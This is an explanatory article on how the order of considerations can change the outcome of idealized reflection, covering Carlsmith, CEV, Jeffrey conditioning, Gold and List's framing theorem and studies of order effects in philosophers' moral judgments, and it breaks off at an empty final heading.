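# Ways to make idealized reflection independent of the order of considerations

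## What order dependence in idealized reflection is

Idealized reflection is a hypothetical process in which a person thinks with far more information, time and skill than anyone has. According to some theories of value, the result of this process shows, or even determines, what that person should value. Philosophers have used the idea to explain how people can be mistaken about their own values, and some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have used it to describe what a very powerful AI system should aim at.

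Order dependence is a problem for all of these uses. Suppose a person would end up with one set of values after encountering certain facts, arguments and experiences in one order, and a different set after encountering the same ones in another order. Then the question of what this person would value after ideal reflection has at least two answers, and the theory provides no way to choose between them. Proposed remedies include repeating the reflection in many orders, resetting the thinker between arguments, and postponing irreversible commitments.

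### Why theories of value appeal to reflection

Idealizing subjectivism, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), is the view most exposed to the difficulty. It holds that something is valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes toward it (desires, commitments, judgments) after some process of idealization. A believer in objective value could agree that a perfectly informed person would value the right things, but would explain this by saying that the person had discovered what was valuable. The idealizing subjectivist thinks there is no such value to discover, because the idealized attitudes themselves make the thing valuable.

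Defining a person's values by what their idealized self would want is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about their values without requiring values that exist independently of people. A cruder subjectivism, on which people should value whatever they now want, leaves no room for such mistakes. Carlsmith gives several examples. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot with no experiences, and he would stop caring in this way if he knew. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject that passion if she saw that it came from a wish to impress a friend. Cindy tries to raise average utility, but would switch to total utility if she learned what her principle implies. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer, but wishes she did not want this. In each case the current attitude seems mistaken in some way, and on this view it is a mistake because it conflicts with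 the attitudes of the person's idealized self.

Alfred's case is easy because he has a goal and a false belief about what serves it, which almost any theory of value can handle. In the other cases, reflection has to turn a person's conflicting desires, principles and second thoughts into a settled set of values. Carlsmith suspects that idealization appeals to people partly because they confuse this larger task with correcting mistakes like Alfred's. Order is also more likely to affect the larger task. The truth about the robot has the same bearing on Alfred's goal whenever he learns it, but Cindy has to weigh a principle against conflicting intuitions, and she may well weigh them differently after ten years of defending the principle in public.

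### Reflective equilibrium, CEV and HCH

One account of the ideal is reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's term for a state in which a person has adjusted their principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit together. One of Carlsmith's characters thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, thinks it permissible to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child, and sees no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These views conflict, so he has to give up at least one. Some philosophers treat the equilibrium he would reach as evidence of what is valuable, and others treat it as what makes things valuable. On either view, reflective equilibrium does not specify how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition, so a single starting point may lead to more than one equilibrium.

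Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later and plainer statement, lists three directions for extrapolating a person: more knowledge of facts, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge, with some gain in self-control. For example, a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations might stop someone from wanting revenge, and a printout of a person's own emotions might end their campaign against green shoes by revealing the bitterness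 behind it. One person might need both the talk and the printout, and the three directions do not determine which should come first.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), devised HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". It models idealized judgment as a person answering a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn, so that far more thought can go into an answer than one person could do in a lifetime. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an introduction to the problem of giving an AI system the right goals, lists HCH among the attempts to specify those goals. Dividing the work keeps each copy's train of thought short, but the person at the top still reads the copies' answers one after another and could have read them in a different order.

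### How order enters

Some terms will help to state the problem exactly. A consideration is any fact, argument or experience that can change a reflecting person's values. A run is one complete course of reflection, from a starting state through a given order of considerations, and its endpoint is the set of values, or the verdict, with which it finishes. Write E(s, o) for the endpoint of a run that starts from state s and takes the considerations in order o. Reflection from s is order dependent if the same considerations have two orders, o and o′, for which

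E(s, o) ≠ E(s, o′).

Path dependence is the wider case, in which the endpoint depends on anything about the route taken, including its order, company and setting.

Carlsmith raises the problem for the ideal of full information. A person could become fully informed in many ways, and might learn a certain fact, read a certain novel or live through a certain experience earlier in one than in another. Carlsmith thinks it possible that these different orders would lead to very different values. He adds that, by hypothesis, the person does all of it eventually. The difference in values therefore can't be due to something that one version of the person has yet to learn.

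Carlsmith gives an example from ordinary life. Someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. The person moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. This is suggestive evidence at most, because the person also missed the people and books of some other town, so the example doesn't separate the effect of order from the effect of omission. Carlsmith claims only that such contingency may persist under better conditions. He also considers skipping the process and imagining the fully informed self directly, but finds that this helps little, because many fully informed minds with different values might have an equally good claim to be the idealized version of the same person.

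A reader named Marcello had made a similar objection in 2008, in a comment now on the forum LessWrong. He was answering Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* (2008), which identifies what is right with a very large computation that includes all the arguments that would sway a person who heard them. A person's present values can then count as an approximation to the morality they would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent". Marcello doubted that it would be coherent even for one person. He argued that the order in which someone heard the arguments, and their mood at the time, "could influence which of the arguments you came to trust". He described human values as "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". God-shatter is Yudkowsky's word for the many separate desires that natural selection left in human beings. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of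 axioms for the whole numbers, and what follows from them does not depend on the order in which anyone proves it.

Marcello also remarked that parts of the brain sometimes settle a moral dilemma by competing, and that the outcome might depend on whether the person has just had a cup of coffee. The effects of coffee and mood are cases of path dependence, while the effect of the sequence of arguments is order dependence in the strict sense. A remedy for one might not fix the other. He finally asked what to do if a moral reasoner who considers all the arguments can end up in more than one "basin of attraction" (a region from which a process always settles in the same place), or if there are no such basins.

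Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed AI should act where coherence exists and refrain where it does not. Arbital recommends the same policy. If extrapolation shows that people agree they don't want a runaway machine to destroy them but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the destruction and leave the toppings alone. If extrapolation finds no coherence anywhere, Arbital recommends suspecting the extrapolation method. This is a reasonable policy for an AI, and it works well when the disagreements are as minor as the one about pizza. But it does not tell a person what to value when their own runs of reflection reach different answers, and the more serious such questions are, the less the AI can do under this policy.

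Yudkowsky's 2004 paper uses the term "spread" for something close to order dependence. Spread occurs when a person's extrapolated volition becomes unpredictable, intractable or random, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. Order dependence can exist without such uncertainty. An AI might calculate with perfect accuracy that one order leads a person to X and the other to Y, and still have no ground for calling either the person's volition.

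No one knows how often this would happen. Experiments have found order effects in people's moral judgments, but the participants were not thinking under anything like ideal conditions. Carlsmith allows that endpoints might converge, or might differ but still agree on a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible idealized version of a person would want to devote their resources to eating bricks, so spending their life that way would be a mistake for that person even if those versions disagreed about other things.

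### Why science has an easier time

The order in which scientists consider evidence can mislead them too. Arbital compares people who agree on CEV but disagree about values to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but accept the same experimental method. The comparison helps show how physics differs from reflection on values. If the physicists read the same experiments in different orders and reached different values for the electron's mass, at least one of them would be wrong, and further measurement could show which. With enough such cases, they could learn to avoid orders of study that tend to mislead.

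Idealizing subjectivists hold that a person's values consist in the endpoint of their reflection, so they cannot test that endpoint as an estimate of something else. Carlsmith contrasts this with telling the time, where the ideal judge is simply the one whose judgments track what time it is. Without an independent fact like the time, idealizing subjectivists have no basis for calling one order of considerations accurate and another misleading.

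Someone who has finished reflecting is also a poor judge of the matter. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about this beforehand may regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it will regard it as having revealed a better way to live. Each verdict comes from the values the person holds at the time, and verdicts on a whole order of considerations have the same defect. Someone who ends at X will usually have reasons, drawn from X itself, to approve of the route that led there.

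For a moral realist, who believes that there are values independent of anyone's attitudes, order dependence is a problem about knowledge. It makes reflection less reliable, and perhaps nobody can tell which endpoint is correct, but one of them may still be correct. Idealizing subjectivists cannot say that one of the endpoints may be the correct one until they find a reason to prefer one run of reflection to another.

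### A worked example

Two considerations are enough to produce order dependence. Consideration A supports view X with strength 3, and consideration B supports view Y with strength 4. The reflecting person begins with no view and adopts whichever view has the most support so far. They also give the view they currently hold a bonus of 2, which represents their attachment to it.

| Order | After one consideration | After both considerations | Endpoint |
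|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | X has 3; the person adopts X | X has 3 + 2 = 5, Y has 4 | X |
| B, then A | Y has 4; the person adopts Y | Y has 4 + 2 = 6, X has 3 | Y |

The person in this example forgets nothing, adds correctly and gives each consideration the same strength whenever it arrives. The order changes the conclusion only because the bonus from attachment is larger than the difference in strength between the considerations. With a bonus of less than 1, both orders would end at Y. Both would also end at Y if B had a strength of 6 instead of 4, because 6 is more than the 5 points behind X.

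The example is based on an idea from Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, the last post in his series on moral anti-realism. Gloor lists the judgment calls that anyone designing a process of moral reflection would have to make, and ordering effects are among them. He suggests a model in which a person's attachment to moral principles grows stronger each time they reach a reflective equilibrium based on everything they know so far. Someone who has met only A is in a small equilibrium of this kind, with X as its principle. Gloor makes the suggestion in a single sentence, and the numbers here are only an illustration of it.

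A fixed bonus also has a weaker effect than the growing attachment Gloor describes. Suppose a third consideration, C, supports Y with strength 2. If the bonus is fixed at 2, a person who meets A, B and C in that order holds X until C arrives, then finds 6 points for Y against 5 for X and switches to Y. All six possible orders now end at Y, so the order dependence is gone. If the bonus instead grows by 2 at every equilibrium, it reaches 4 by the time C arrives. X then leads by 7 points to 6, so C comes too late to change the person's mind, while anyone who began with B would still end at Y.

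B is stronger than A, and only attachment ever keeps X in place, but these facts make Y the right answer only if attachment is a distortion. Sometimes it surely is, as when a person clings to a theory because they have published it. But people also grow attached to a home town or a family that they might easily not have had, and few of them regard that attachment as an error. Carlsmith uses this case to cast doubt on the rule that an influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. He also asks what could count as a bias in matters of value when there is no independent truth to be biased away from. Someone who wants to set the bonus to zero has to answer him, and the answer will itself involve a judgment about what matters.

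Three questions therefore apply to any remedy for order dependence:

- Does it remove the dependence, so that a person who would have met A first and a person who would have met B first reach the same endpoint?
- What does it cost, whether in time and computation or in things that the person might have wanted to keep, such as memory, loyalty or the capacity to learn from experience?
- Which order does it favor, or which position in an order, and is there a stated reason for favoring it?

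A privileged order is one that a procedure favors without a stated reason. In this example, a rule that everyone should hear the stronger consideration first would pass the first question's test, because every run would begin with B and end at Y. The rule would also take very little effort to apply, if someone could measure strength before the reflection began. But it gets its single answer by fixing the order in advance, and whoever proposes it still has to explain why the stronger consideration should also benefit from attachment.

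## When the order of learning can change a verdict

Attachment is only one of the things that can make order matter, and the general condition for order independence does not mention it. Think of each consideration as an operation on a person's state of mind. Consideration A takes the person from a state s to a new state, written A(s), and consideration B does likewise. Meeting A first and B second leaves the person in the state B(A(s)). The two updates commute if, for every state s that the person could be in,

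B(A(s)) = A(B(s)).

If every pair of considerations commutes, the endpoint doesn't depend on their order, however many there are. Repeatedly swapping neighboring considerations can turn any order into any other. Because each pair commutes, a swap doesn't change the person's state after considering both, and the rest of the sequence proceeds as before.

Updates that commute ensure order independence, but different orders can sometimes give the same result even when the updates don't commute. In the earlier example with a fixed bonus, A and B didn't commute, yet every order gave the same result once C was added. This depended on how strong C happened to be. Guaranteeing order independence before knowing what the considerations are requires updates that commute.

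### Conditioning on fixed evidence

Bayesian conditioning is the standard rule for revising probabilities when a person becomes certain of a piece of evidence. On learning E, the person replaces the probability of every hypothesis H with its old probability given E:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

Suppose they then learn F and apply the rule again. They divide their new probability of "H and F" by their new probability of F. Each of these already contains a division by P(E), which cancels, and what remains is

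P(H and E and F) / P(E and F).

Since "E and F" is the same proposition as "F and E", learning F first would have given the same result. The proof requires only that E and F have some chance of both being true, and that each stays the same whichever is learned first.

Order independence does not require each piece of evidence to have the same force whenever it arrives. Suppose that testimony from either of two witnesses would by itself triple the odds that a suspect was at the scene. (The odds are the probability for divided by the probability against, so a probability of 0.7 is odds of 7/3.) But the witnesses have talked to each other, so their testimonies together only quadruple the odds. Whoever speaks first multiplies the odds by 3, and the other then multiplies them by 4/3. Hearing one witness changes how much the other counts, which is a form of carry-over, but the odds still end up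 multiplied by 4 in either order.

### Jeffrey's rule

Most of what people meet in reflection does not make them certain of anything. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green, without learning any proposition for sure. Jeffrey's rule starts from the new level of confidence. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be the possible answers to some question, exactly one of which is true. The experience leads the person to give them new probabilities e₁, …, eₙ, and changes nothing about how likely other things are given each answer. If p stands for the old probabilities, the new probability of any proposition A is

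q(A) = e₁ p(A given E₁) + … + eₙ p(A given Eₙ).

Ordinary conditioning is the special case in which one of the answers gets a probability of 1.

Now suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.5 to the cloth being green. One glimpse comes with the instruction "set it to 0.7" and another with the instruction "set it to 0.4". The person ends at 0.4 if they follow the instructions in that order and at 0.7 if they follow them in reverse, because the later instruction replaces the earlier one.

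The result changes if the instructions specify how far to move instead of where to stop. Moving from even odds to a probability of 0.7 multiplies the odds by 7/3, and moving from even odds to 0.4 multiplies them by 2/3.

| Order | Following the target probabilities | Following the odds multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 first | 0.5, then 0.7, then 0.4 | odds of 1, then 7/3, then 14/9 |
| 0.4 first | 0.5, then 0.4, then 0.7 | odds of 1, then 2/3, then 14/9 |

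Odds of 14/9 are a probability of 14/23, or about 0.61. Multiplication commutes, so the order of the glimpses makes no difference.

In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) separates two implications of Bayes' rule and tests whether people satisfy them. One is order independence. The other, which she calls prior sufficiency, is that a person's latest probabilities should contain everything from past information that still matters. Someone who follows the target probabilities needs only their latest probabilities to update, so they have not forgotten anything they need, but they are still not order independent. A designer of idealized reflection therefore has to check for the two properties separately.

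The two instructions can concern different questions. In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner corrects the arithmetic of an example in which Jeffrey used four possibilities with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. E is the proposition that one of the first two is true, with a probability of 0.3, and F is the proposition that the first or the fourth is true, with a probability of 0.5. The instructions are to set E to 0.5 and to set F to 0.5. A person who begins with E shifts probability toward the first two possibilities, which lowers F to 19/42, or about 0.45. Setting F back to 0.5 then lowers E to about 0.49. A person who begins with F changes nothing, because F is already at 0.5, and then sets E to 0.5, which leaves F at about 0.45.

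The same instruction has an effect in one order but not in the other. Wagner reports a theorem by Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell that two revisions that set target probabilities give the same result in either order if and only if neither changes the probabilities of the answers to the other's question. This condition will rarely hold in reflection on values, since a view on one moral question usually has some bearing on the next.

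### The dispute over what the example shows

Some philosophers saw the failure to commute as a defect in Jeffrey's rule. Wagner traces their complaint to two principles. The first is that people who learn the same things in different orders should end up with the same probabilities. The second is that learning the same thing should always lead to the same new probability. Wagner accepts the first but calls the second "profoundly mistaken", because a person's new probability depends on all their evidence, old and new, and so cannot measure what the new experience contributed. He credits this reason to Rudolf Carnap's letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s.

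The cloth example illustrates Carnap's point. Moving from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies a person's odds by 2/3, while moving from 0.7 to 0.4 multiplies them by 2/7, which takes much stronger evidence. The runs that end at 0.4 and at 0.7 therefore contain four different experiences, not the same two in a different order, even though both runs have the same two target numbers. Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative*, also approaches the question by considering what makes two sensory experiences the same.

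Hartry Field worked out the repair in 1978. He measured what a person learns from an experience by the ratio of new odds to old odds, which statisticians call a Bayes factor. If each experience has the same Bayes factors in both orders, the endpoints agree. Wagner showed in 2002 that, under a mild condition, the endpoints agree only if the Bayes factors are the same. The condition is roughly that any two answers to one question are both compatible with some single answer to the other. The method has to use odds. Jeffrey tried to simplify it by using ratios of new to old probabilities, but in his own example the intermediate "probabilities" added up to 441/437. A probability can double only if it is 0.5 or less, whereas odds can double from any point short of certainty. Jeffrey later found that he could rescale the figures at each step, but he never published the correction, and Wagner wrote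 his note to record it.

In 1980 Daniel Garber raised a difficulty for Field, who had treated the multiplier as the direct effect of a sensory stimulus. If it is, a second look at the same cloth by the same candle should multiply the odds again. With a multiplier of 7/3, a person who starts at 0.5 would reach 0.7 after one look, about 0.84 after two and about 0.93 after three, and would approach certainty with further looks. Wagner replies that the mathematics doesn't depend on Field's physical interpretation. The multiplier can stand for what the person has learned, and a repeated look teaches them little or nothing. This seems right, but it means that the experience alone doesn't determine the multiplier. The blog post *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* quickly sets aside proposals that tie each experience to a fixed new probability or to a fixed set of Bayes factors.

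The same difficulty arises with arguments about values. If twenty friends give a person the same argument for vegetarianism, the person has still heard only one argument. A procedure that raised their confidence each time they heard it would make the result depend on how often their friends repeated it.

Background knowledge can also make the order matter. Suppose the person learns that the candle stands behind green glass, which makes every cloth look green. If they learn this before the glimpse, the glimpse should leave them at 0.5. If they learn it afterwards, they are already at 0.7 and should return to 0.5, but they can do so only if they remember that the increase came from a glimpse by that candle. Someone who recorded only the number 0.7 would stay there. A full Bayesian avoids this by treating "I had a greenish glimpse by this candle" as evidence and conditioning on it along with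 the fact about the glass. To repair the update rule, the person must therefore both change the arithmetic and keep a record of what each of their views rests on.

Stating considerations as multipliers has the considerable merit of favoring no order, but it requires a strength for each consideration that someone can fix independently of the run of reflection. A moral realist can at least make sense of such a strength as the ratio of how likely the evidence is if a moral claim is true to how likely it is if the claim is false. An idealizing subjectivist has no moral truth to put into that ratio except the endpoint of reflection, which the multipliers are supposed to produce. The subjectivist could instead take the strengths from the person's present dispositions, but those may conflict.

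### Gold and List on inconsistent dispositions

Natalie Gold and Christian List, in *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), examine how conflicting dispositions affect yes-or-no verdicts. They study framing effects, in which people decide the same problem differently depending on how it is presented. On their account, a framing effect occurs when different presentations lead a person to consider the relevant propositions in different orders, and those orders lead to different decisions. The first condition is for psychologists to investigate, and the second is a matter of logic.

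In this model, a person starts with dispositions to accept or reject various propositions and considers the propositions one at a time. If their earlier verdicts settle the next proposition, they accept what those verdicts entail. Otherwise, they follow their initial disposition. They never revise an earlier verdict.

Carlsmith's character with the expensive suit is an example. Let p be the claim that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save the suit, and q the claim that it is wrong to buy the suit instead of paying to save a distant child. He is disposed to accept p, to reject q and, because the cases seem alike to him, to accept "if p then q", which here rules out only that p is true and q is false. He could consider the three claims in six orders, but the result depends only on which claim comes last.

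| Considered last | What his first two verdicts entail | Where he ends |
|---|---|---|
| q | q is true | Buying the suit is wrong, and so is letting the nearby child drown |
| If p then q | The conditional is false | Letting the nearby child drown is wrong, buying the suit is not, and the cases differ |
| p | p is false | Neither is wrong |

He accepts q in two of the six orders and rejects it in the other four. Each of the three final positions is consistent, so he cannot tell by checking for contradictions that he would have reached a different one in another order.

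Gold and List proved that the decision on a proposition varies with the order of consideration if and only if the person's initial dispositions are implicitly inconsistent with respect to that proposition. This means that the person is disposed to accept one consistent set of claims that entails the proposition and another that entails its negation. Here, one set contains p and "if p then q", which together entail q, and the other contains only the rejection of q.

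To prove one half of the theorem, suppose there are two such sets, one entailing the proposition and the other its negation. The person could start with the members of the first set. Since that set is consistent, no verdict on an earlier member can force them to reject a later one, so they accept every member and then have to accept the proposition. If they started with the other set, they would have to reject the proposition. To prove the other half, suppose that one order leads to acceptance and another to rejection. In the order that leads to acceptance, every verdict either followed the person's disposition or followed logically from earlier verdicts. The verdicts that followed a disposition therefore form a consistent set that entails the proposition. By the same reasoning, the other order yields a consistent set that entails its negation.

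People can easily have dispositions of this kind without noticing. No two of the suit owner's three dispositions contradict each other, so he would have to consider all three together to see the problem. Someone with hundreds of moral opinions might have conflicts that appear only when a dozen opinions are considered together.

### Who decides what gives way

The theorem suggests that making the person's dispositions consistent before reflection begins would remove the dependence on order. Within the model, if no consistent set of claims that the person is disposed to accept entails q while another entails its negation, then every order gives the same verdict on q.

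But the suit owner can repair his dispositions by accepting q, giving up the conditional, or giving up p. These are the same three positions that the different orders led him to. The order previously determined which one he reached, though no one intended it to, and now someone has to choose deliberately. If the designers of the procedure choose, the result will depend partly on their values instead of his. If he chooses by reflection, he will meet the arguments for each option in some order, and that order could affect his choice.

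He could follow a rule, such as always giving up the claim in which he has the least confidence. If he assigns p a probability of 0.95, the conditional 0.7 and not-q 0.9, he gives up the conditional, whatever order he considers them in. This looks more reasonable than giving up the last claim because it came last. But the rule requires a measure of his confidence before he has thought the matter through, and that confidence may depend partly on the order in which he met these questions when growing up.

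His probabilities are incoherent, since anyone who gives p a probability of 0.95 and the conditional 0.7 must give q at least 0.65, and he gives it 0.1. But someone can coherently give p 0.7, the conditional 0.7 and q 0.4. They do so if they think it 40% likely that p and q are both true, 30% likely that p is true and q false, and 30% likely that both are false. If they accept whatever is more likely than not, they will be disposed to accept p and the conditional and to reject q. By Gold and List's theorem, their verdict will then vary with the order, even though their probabilities are coherent.

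The mistake in that case is rounding each probability to a yes or a no along the way and then treating the rounded verdicts as fixed. Keeping the probabilities until the end avoids this without requiring anyone to give up a disposition. A person who finally has to act on q will use a probability of 0.4, whatever order they learned things in. This works only for conflicts that come from rounding. The suit owner, who is nearly certain of two claims and fairly confident of a third that doesn't fit with them, still has to change his mind about something.

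### When an order effect is learning

Sometimes a person judges a later case differently because an earlier one taught them something. MacIver, in *Order dependence in preference elicitation*, describes a choice between $100 for certain and $200 if a set of 1,000 logical formulas is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true and false to their variables makes all of them true at once. Finding such an assignment could take an enormous amount of computation, so he takes the $100. But suppose someone first offers him $200 if one particular assignment works. Checking an assignment is much easier than finding one, so he checks it, sees that it works and takes the $200. When he then faces the original choice, he already knows the formulas are satisfiable and takes the $200 again.

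His choice on the satisfiability question depends on the order, but he always prefers more money to less and makes no error in either case. MacIver points out that if people had to stay consistent with their first answer, someone who first turned down the gamble would have to keep turning it down, even when the easier question could have earned them another $100. The rule against revising earlier verdicts in Gold and List's model would have the same effect.

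People can also learn from questions about their own opinions. The Bayesian model that de Barros (2021) helped devise treats each question as a small experiment in which respondents reflect on what they believe, and it produces order effects. This is compatible with the proof that conditioning commutes, because the proof assumes fixed evidence, while in this model answering a question produces some of the evidence.

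Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, distinguish updating effects from genuine ordering effects. An updating effect appears in judgments people make partway through a set of cases, when those who saw case A first have seen something the others have not. A genuine ordering effect appears in judgments people make after seeing all the cases. The paper answers the argument that moral and philosophical intuitions are unreliable because they vary with order. They reply that there is good evidence for order effects if the term includes updating effects, but that order effects in this broad sense do not make a judgment untrustworthy. The evidence for genuine ordering effects alone, they say, is weak, and if every judgment subject to them were untrustworthy, then perception, memory, testimony and deliberate reasoning would be untrustworthy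 too.

Horne and Livengood say in a note that if we know nothing else about a judgment, an updating effect is no reason to think it unreliable. They do not claim that updating is always sound. Someone might have updated on an irrelevant feature of the earlier case.

Their defense works well for reliability but helps idealizing subjectivism less. People can tolerate some order effects in perception because they can look again, measure or ask someone else. The idealizing subjectivist has no such check, as the comparison with physics showed, so even a small, rare ordering effect is a problem for the theory if it persists to the end of the run. But updating effects are harmless to the theory if they disappear by the end, since every complete run includes all the considerations.

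One way to tell the two apart is to let everyone answer the earlier questions again after they have met all the considerations. MacIver would go back to the satisfiability question, take the $200 and end up agreeing with himself. If two runs still disagree after this review, some part of the updating does not commute, because both runs now contain the same facts.

A second test could help distinguish learning from sticking to an earlier verdict. One group would study case A without judging it, and another would give a verdict on A, before both moved on to case B. Both groups would have the same chance to learn from A, but only the second would have a verdict to stay consistent with. If the order effect appeared only in the second group, attachment to that verdict or a wish to seem consistent would be a more likely explanation than learning.

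Horne and Livengood describe an experiment with similar safeguards. Horne and his colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a number of controversial beliefs, gave them a dilemma about a transplant, and asked about the beliefs again. The dilemma was meant to shift one of those beliefs. To keep participants from adjusting a remembered answer, the experimenters hid that belief among others, hid the dilemma among other dilemmas, and used a scale with labels only at its ends. These precautions make it more likely that the second ratings expressed what participants then believed, but they do not show whether the dilemma gave participants a good reason to change their minds.

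In some cases the sequence is part of the evidence. Horne and Livengood discuss an example of Lange's in which a child sees her mother laugh and then scowl. They ask whether the child has one experience or two, and whether the time of each is part of what she experiences. If it is, a laugh followed by a scowl is different evidence from a scowl followed by a laugh, and she may rightly draw different conclusions. This would not be order dependence as defined here, which requires the same considerations in both orders. But the definition must limit what counts as part of a consideration. If every argument included the time at which the person heard it, no two runs would contain the same considerations, and order dependence would be impossible by definition. The time should count only when it bears on the question, as it does for the mother's mood but usually doesn't for an argument about suits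 and drowning children.

Legal precedent is harder to classify. A court that follows its earlier rulings behaves much like the person in Gold and List's model, and two courts with the same judges and the same cases could arrive at different law because the cases came up in a different order. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes case order effects as well established in moral psychology but rarely studied in law. An earlier ruling gives a court a real reason to rule the same way later, because people have made contracts and plans that rely on it. A person reflecting alone on what to value seldom has that reason, since usually no one has yet relied on their first verdict.

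## Whether more reflection removes the effect by itself

The simplest remedy for order dependence is to let the idealized thinker keep reflecting, in the hope that every order eventually leads to the same conclusions. Unlike courts, which seldom rehear old cases in light of later ones, the thinker can revisit earlier conclusions as often as they like. This remedy would require only more time and would favor no order, so the main question is whether further reflection would make the conclusions converge.

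Carlsmith takes seriously the hope that, after some point, no further thinking time or checking of the reasoning would change the conclusion. A complete run already contains every consideration, so further reflection can only mean going over them again. Suppose two orders leave a person one point apart on some scale of approval, and each round of review multiplies the gap by r. If r is 1/2, ten rounds reduce the gap to less than a thousandth of a point. If r is 1, the gap stays the same. If each review makes the person more attached to the view they hold, as Gloor suggests, r could be greater than 1.

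The idea of reflection does not by itself determine how large r is. In a comment on his essay, Carlsmith calls this an empirical question and guesses that individual thinkers would show "a fair amount of sensitivity to initial conditions".

Convergence in the limit also requires choosing a procedure to extend. Carlsmith imagines defining a person's values as what they would want if ten copies of them thought for a thousand years, with another ten copies checking every step. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years. Adding copies and adding years extend reflection in different ways, and each might converge on a different result. So he also needs to hope that a wide variety of procedures would reach roughly the same conclusions.

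### Professional philosophers and trolley cases

If reflection removes order effects, moral philosophers should show smaller ones than other people, because they have thought about some moral questions for years. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave pairs of moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some pairs came from the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Others contrasted drunk driving that kills someone with drunk driving that happens to harm nobody, or snatching a life preserver from a drowning person with failing to offer them one's own. All the groups showed order effects of similar size.

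In *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. They also judged either Push, in which someone saves the five by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone uses a lever to drop a person into its path. The rating scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

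| Case | Mean rating when it came first | Mean rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

On average, participants who judged diverting the boxcar first rated it mildly good, while those who judged it second rated it very slightly bad. Participants were also less likely to give Switch and Push the same moral rating if they began with Switch (24%) than if they began with Push (45%).

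Philosophers shifted about as much as everyone else. One analysis hinted at a smaller effect among them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these issues (20%) or a stable opinion about them beforehand (40%) shifted no less. Among professors who specialized in ethics, the share who rated the two trolley cases alike rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second, compared with a rise from 42% to 52% among the other philosophers. This comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of several, so it is weak evidence that specialists are more sensitive to order, but it gives no sign that they are less sensitive.

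Knowing about framing effects didn't help either. In a standard test of these effects, participants chose between a safe program and a gamble in two disasters, one described by the number of people who would be saved and the other by the number who would die. On the first disaster, 79% of philosophers took the gamble when the description mentioned deaths and 32% when it mentioned lives saved. On the second, participants' answers shifted toward those the first description had encouraged. The shifts were no smaller among the 62% of philosophers who had heard of framing effects, although nobody had warned them about order in particular.

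In the most direct test of reflection, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked a random half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took a median of 98 seconds over the first trolley case, twice as long as the others. Their verdicts also differed, with only 39% rating the two trolley cases alike, compared with 54% of the others. But the order effect was not detectably smaller in this group.

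An experiment with one extra minute of reflection is very weak evidence about what a thousand years would do. Suppose reflection closes 1% of the remaining gap each minute. The experiment could not have detected a change that small, yet less than a millionth of the gap would remain after a day of continuous reflection. The data are equally consistent with a gap that never closes. The philosophers had whole careers in which to reflect, but few of them can have spent those years checking whether the order of the cases had swayed their own verdicts.

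Participants who rated Switch first had not yet seen Push, so the change in the Switch ratings is an updating effect by Horne and Livengood's distinction. It might have vanished if everyone had rated Switch again at the end.

A question about moral principles is more relevant to idealizing subjectivism, because participants answered it after seeing all the cases. It concerned the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. In the 2012 study, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first, and 46% after seeing it second. The 2015 figures, 59% and 62%, did not detectably differ.

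The later study is not a clean refutation, because the disaster cases came between the trolley cases and the question, and only 66 philosophers took part under conditions close to the original ones, too few for a useful comparison. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed order effects in philosophers' judgments of cases. The evidence for order effects is therefore good for judgments made partway through a series, but weak for the views people hold once they have seen everything.

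### Why the shift mostly runs one way

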